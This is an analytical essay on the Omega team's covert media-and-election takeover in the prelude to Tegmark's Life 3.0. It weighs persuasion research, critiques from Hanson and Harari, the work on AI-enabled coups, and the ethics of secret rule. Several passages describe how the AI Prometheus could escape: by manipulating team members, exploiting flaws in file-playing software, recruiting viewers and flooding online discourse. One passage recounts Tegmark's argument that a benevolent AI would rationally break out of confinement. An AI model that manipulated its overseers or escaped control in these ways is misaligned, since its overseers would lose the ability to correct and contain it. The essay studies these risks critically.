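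These conditions still differed somewhat from ordinary life, because Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and the participants knew they were in a study. The researchers also told the chatbot to be discreet. A determined company could make its chatbot push harder, but at a greater risk of discovery.

### How many votes would it take?

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's effect on an election depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. Suppose the Omegas' channels reach 40% of voters and raise a party's share among them by 5 percentage points. The party's total share rises by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. In a two-party race, this is enough to turn a 50–50 tie into a 52–48 win, but not into a landslide.

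The persuasion rates for Fox News give a rough idea of what a landslide would require. Suppose a party with the seven slogans starts at 40% of the vote, which leaves 60% to win over, and turnout stays the same.

| Share of opposing viewers won over | Party's vote if 40% of voters watch | Party's vote if everyone watches |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40.7% | 41.8% |
| 8% | 41.9% | 44.8% |
| 11% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
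| 28% | 46.7% | 56.8% |

Only the highest rate would produce anything close to a landslide. DellaVigna and Kaplan got that rate by counting only people who had watched for at least half an hour. To apply it to a whole country, we have to assume that everyone would watch that much and that people who now avoid the channel are as easy to persuade as those who chose it.

The Omegas' gains could add up over many years, though. If everyone watched, the party persuaded 8% of its remaining opponents at each election, and nobody changed back, its vote share would pass 60% at the fifth. The Italian and Fox News effects both lasted for years, which makes this more believable. But in the chatbot experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, and the Fox viewers who watched CNN soon returned to their old views.

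The Omegas also have advantages that persuaders in experiments have not had. They own much of the competition, and Fox News had a weaker effect in towns with more channels, which suggests that this would help. Prometheus is also far more capable than any model in these studies, but it is unclear how much more persuasive that would make it. Hackenburg and Tappin's team estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points, and they mention theories that people can be persuaded only so far. Better training methods added more than scale did, and Prometheus is very good at improving AI systems.

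However, many voters don't follow politics closely, and those who do are often the hardest to persuade. The Fox viewers learned new facts from CNN and thought a little less of Trump, but showed no change in how they voted. People also hear other views from family, colleagues and local parties, whom the Omegas cannot simply buy. The plan has to overcome these obstacles in country after country, but nearly all the evidence here comes from a few Western democracies.

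Persuasion alone therefore looks too weak to produce the landslides in the tale, unless Prometheus is far better at it than anything yet tested. But the Omegas also give voters jobs, clinics and schools. If most people are better off as a result, the Omegas' media only need to make sure that the party they support gets the credit, without changing anyone's political beliefs.

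## What have Tegmark and his critics said about the plan?

Tegmark doubts that the Omegas' plan would go as smoothly as it does in the prelude. In chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*, he asks readers to skim the tale again, then points out what could go wrong.

Tegmark divides an AI takeover into three steps. Someone builds AI that matches humans, uses it to create superintelligence, and then uses or releases the superintelligence to take over the world. He thinks the first step is hard to rule out and that the second could easily follow, because such an AI could design better versions of itself. On the third, he argues that humans dominate other animals by outsmarting them, and a superintelligence could likewise dominate humans. He finds these arguments "frustratingly vague", so he also tells a detailed story.

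Tegmark puts the tale at the fast and dramatic end of what might happen, and says it isn't necessarily the most likely future. He argues that unless people can show such a takeover to be extremely unlikely, they should understand it well enough to take precautions. This argument can hold even if the Omegas would probably fail.

### Where the plan could go wrong

Tegmark says he doesn't know what the Omegas ultimately want. Their chief executive might secretly have goals like Hitler's or Stalin's, or he might start with good intentions and become corrupted by power. With Prometheus, he could monitor everyone's messages, calls and movements, then make them wear bracelets that punish disobedience. Human police sometimes refuse to carry out atrocities, but an automated system would carry them out. Such a state could begin where the prelude ends, and Tegmark thinks people would find it virtually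 impossible to overthrow.

A government might also find out about the project. Tegmark thought it would be hard to hide something so large from state surveillance even in 2017, and that progress in AI might make it harder. Armed agents could arrest the Omegas and seize Prometheus, and they might really be working for a foreign government or a competitor. The media strategy adds to this risk, because people would ask how a company overtook Netflix in two months.

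Tegmark considers it "highly likely" that Prometheus would escape. It might manipulate a member of the team, or take advantage of producing far more material than the Omegas can check. Even the films, which the Omegas consider safe, might help it get out, because a film is a computer file and the software that plays it can have flaws. Prometheus might also recruit a viewer to help.

Stricter security would help, but Prometheus would still be extremely persuasive and able to offer people much of what they want. Tegmark thinks it might win over several Omegas at once. The Omegas rely on this persuasiveness to win elections around the world, but hope to resist it themselves.

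In Tegmark's version of the escape, Prometheus takes over much faster than the Omegas did. It fills the internet with its own articles, comments, product reviews and videos until it dominates the global conversation. It also hires human spokespeople, who don't realise that nearly all the colleagues they meet on video calls are simulated.

### Could one small team get so far ahead?

The plan also fails if the Omegas have a serious competitor, so they have to stay ahead for years. Competition would cut their income from films as well as from MTurk. If two companies could produce endless good series for almost nothing, they would keep undercutting each other, and a 49-cent episode would soon sell for much less. That would leave little money for news channels that make a loss.

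Tegmark argues, crediting the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, that a fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome more likely. If an AI becomes vastly superhuman within days, its owners can take control before anyone copies it. If the same progress takes decades, other companies have time to catch up.

How much a 30-day lead matters depends on how fast the AI improves. If an AI's capability doubles every *d* days and a rival is 30 days behind on the same path, the leader is 2^(30/*d*) times as capable. The leader is about a billion times as capable if capability doubles daily, but only 6% ahead if it doubles once a year. Capability isn't really a single number, but the lead could be decisive in the first case and barely noticeable in the second.

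Tegmark gives two reasons why Prometheus improves in hours. The Omegas had made up for poor early software with vast hardware, so better software could bring large gains without new machines. They had also stored much of the web, which gave Prometheus plenty to learn from once it could. But he adds that an intelligence explosion could begin only once the AI was much cheaper than human programmers. If it cost $1 million for each hour of human-level work, its owners would keep paying people to improve it.

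The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he accepts that a team with a fast enough way to improve its AI could stay ahead if it kept the method secret. But he points out that this is little evidence that any team will find such a method. Technology has mostly advanced gradually, and leading teams have usually been only slightly ahead. He thinks the closest precedent for Prometheus is the human ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and even with that ability, humans took roughly a million years to take over the world.

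Hanson also doubts that an AI could become generally intelligent first and then quickly learn whatever skills it needed, because people mostly learn specific skills. Students struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. A commenter on Overcoming Bias compared Prometheus to a factory that can make anything, including more factories. The first person to own such a factory would soon control the economy, but real factories specialise and depend on one another, so the whole economy grows together. The commenter thought the dispute depended on whether intelligence is a fairly simple process, which one team might discover, or a collection of many specialised parts.

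Hanson gets one detail wrong when he says Prometheus manages without vast amounts of hardware, since Tegmark's explanation depends on the Omegas having it. That hardware makes the speed somewhat more believable, though a rival could buy computers too.

To keep such a lead secret, a team would also have to keep independent evaluators away, and in the tale no outsider examines the Omegas' research. METR, an organisation that informs the public about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, has published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

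Competition would threaten the news channels as well as the profits. A rival with a comparable AI could trace the shell companies and tell viewers that channels on opposite sides had the same owner.

### Does the takeover need superintelligence, or elections?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks much weaker AI could undermine democracy. His Guardian review of *Life 3.0*, reprinted in Gulf News as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, doesn't discuss the Omegas. But he expects that, long before superintelligence, "rather crude and dumb AI" will be able to predict people's feelings, make choices for them and manipulate their desires. Once an algorithm knows people better than they know themselves, he argues, elections become obsolete. This wouldn't take a secret team with a political programme, and Harari is more worried about hordes of bots trying to sell people things.

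Harari's argument depends on detailed knowledge of each person, and tailoring messages to individuals added very little in the chatbot experiments. He has more intimate data in mind, including biological data, so those experiments don't rule out what he describes. But they give little reason to think elections are close to becoming obsolete.

An AI's owners might also seize power without persuading most voters. Tegmark notes that the chief executive could have moved faster if he had cared less about approval and elections, by having Prometheus design weapons that his opponents didn't understand. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that people who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace.

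One danger Davidson and colleagues describe is that a few people might have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, designing weapons, hacking and persuading. The Omegas fit this closely, but they rely on persuasion for most of their political power, while Davidson and colleagues treat it as one useful ability among several. The Omegas also need millions of people to vote for their allies and work for their companies. This makes their takeover less violent than a coup, but slower and easier to disrupt, because voters can change their minds.

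### Whose plan is it?

Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world*, a sceptical article from October 2018, objects that Tegmark never explains why Prometheus wants anything or why it would have a plan. In the prelude, Prometheus doesn't need to want anything, because the Omegas decide to make money, start news channels and win elections, and it works out how.

The objection matters more for the version in which Prometheus escapes, but Tegmark does give a reason for the escape. If the Omegas have given Prometheus the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible, it could do this sooner by getting free. He asks readers to imagine being the only person over the age of five to survive a disease, and being locked up by a group of young children who ask for help. An adult who cared about the children would still try to get out, because explaining everything through the bars would take too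 long.

This argument requires Prometheus to keep pursuing one broad goal, but not to have feelings. An AI that finished each task and stopped would have much less reason to escape. Tegmark assumes that the Omegas built one with a broad goal, though the prelude would work with either kind.

Tom Johnson, a technical writer, gets this distinction right in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'* (2026), explaining that the researchers keep Prometheus confined and use it to carry out a stealthy takeover themselves. But he compares the tale with the opening of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and says both show an AI taking over in ways people wouldn't expect. The comparison works for the hidden, economic route to power, but it overlooks who is in charge. People worried about the Omegas would want to know who owns the news channels and controls the AI, and making Prometheus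 more obedient would only strengthen its owners.

Mind Matters also doubts that audiences would enjoy so many films with a message. Tegmark does assume that films about nuclear war would become blockbusters, but by the time they come out, the company has spent about two years building an audience with comedies and gripping series.

A related doubt is whether Prometheus could understand people without living among them. Impett writes in New Left Review that many AI researchers would question whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter rather than by touching things. This looks like less of a problem now that language models, which learn largely from text, have out-argued champion debaters.

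Impett also complains that Tegmark says more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, let alone their role in global capitalism. This complaint applies less to the prelude, where the Omegas gain power by buying rivals, replacing workers and taking over public services. But Tegmark presents all this as the work of one unusually clever company. Johnson thinks competition between companies and countries is already steering AI, so he finds the principles that Tegmark's institute helped develop at its 2017 Asilomar conference somewhat naive.

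### Tegmark's later work on the news

Tegmark discussed media and power again in *#133*, by Wiblin and Harris (2022), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that conquering the world once took an invasion, but now controlling a country's flow of information is enough, because whoever controls it can keep winning elections. The measured effects of news on voting suggest that this claim is too strong. He also worried that the first company to build general AI might take over its government, much as he thinks tobacco and oil companies captured their regulators.

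By then, he had started a news website called Improve the News. He says he did so because he had made a New Year's resolution not to complain about problems unless he tried to fix them, and because he had free time when MIT closed during the pandemic. The site collected about 5,000 articles a day from 100 newspapers and used machine learning to group those about the same event. Readers could move sliders to see coverage from the left or right, or from sources more or less critical of the establishment. Journalists then separated the agreed facts from each side's account, and the site sometimes added forecasts.

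Tegmark counts something as a fact if newspapers across the political spectrum agree on it. If a left-leaning paper and a right-leaning one both report that a politician paid a fine, it probably happened. But this test works only if the outlets are independent, which the Omegas' supposedly rival channels are not.

Tegmark had found a milder form of this problem in real newspapers. He and Samantha D'Alonzo, an MIT student, used a program to predict which of 100 newspapers had published each of a million articles. Phrases such as "undocumented immigrants" or "illegal aliens" often identified the newspaper. The phrases separated left-leaning newspapers from right-leaning ones, and large newspapers from small ones that were more critical of the establishment. Tegmark argues that readers easily miss a bias that all the large newspapers share.

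Improve the News also tried to describe each view in terms its supporters would accept. Tegmark cites work by MIT professor David Rand suggesting that people are often interested in opposing views if someone presents them respectfully. The Omegas' channels similarly soften their tone. Unlike the Omegas, who hide their role, the site showed readers where each article came from and let them choose what to see. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that many people would read such a dry site, a problem the Omegas avoid by starting with entertainment.

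Tegmark was also wary of government-backed fact-checking. He said that once people trust an organisation, powerful groups will try to control it. The Omegas go further by creating trusted news channels to use later.

### Is the takeover wrong if most people are better off?

Tegmark asks readers how they feel about the Omegas' plan, assuming it works, and whether they would want to prevent it. He doesn't give his own answer. The question is difficult because the channels' reports seem to be true and most voters think their lives are improving. There are fewer conflicts, less poverty and better schools. Anyone who wants to stop the Omegas has to explain why people should give up these gains or risk losing them.

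The Omegas defend their plan by arguing that someone less idealistic would otherwise build such an AI first. This might justify hiding Prometheus from governments that would steal it. But every other team could say the same about the Omegas, and the argument doesn't explain why voters still can't know who owns their news channels after years of election victories.

True reports don't make up for this secrecy. Suppose a financial adviser gives a client accurate figures about a fund without mentioning that he owns it. The client may make money, but she would have asked harder questions if she had known. The Omegas' viewers are in a similar position when they watch a programme that supports the seven slogans, because they don't know that the channel's owner stands to gain power.

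The elections therefore don't show that people agreed to be ruled by the Omegas. If voters would have accepted the arrangement, the Omegas could have told them the truth once they were safe from attack; otherwise, they won only by deceiving them. SuperSummary's study guide calls it ironic that the team promotes democracy and then replaces governments with rulers nobody elected. The guide suggests that Tegmark seems to agree with the Omegas' programme but not their methods. In the podcast, however, he calls himself a "big democracy fan" and says that the power of AI should be in the hands of the people. He asks listeners to imagine their least favourite political leader in charge of the best AI, and gradually of the whole planet.

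Even someone who cares only about people's welfare has a reason to worry about rulers no one can remove. Suppose each leader of the Omegas has a 90% chance of being benevolent. The chance of at least one bad leader among five in a row is then 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Voters in a working democracy could remove that leader at the next election, but under the Omegas, one bad leader might undo everything the earlier ones achieved.

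Tegmark notes in chapter 4 that people may overthrow a government that gives them too little in return for their obedience. By the end of the tale, they would find this very hard because national governments have little money, armies seem unnecessary, and the Omegas control the news that people would need to organise opposition. The Omegas could reduce the danger by revealing what they own and letting voters dismiss the leaders of the Humanitarian Alliance, but Tegmark never shows them doing either.
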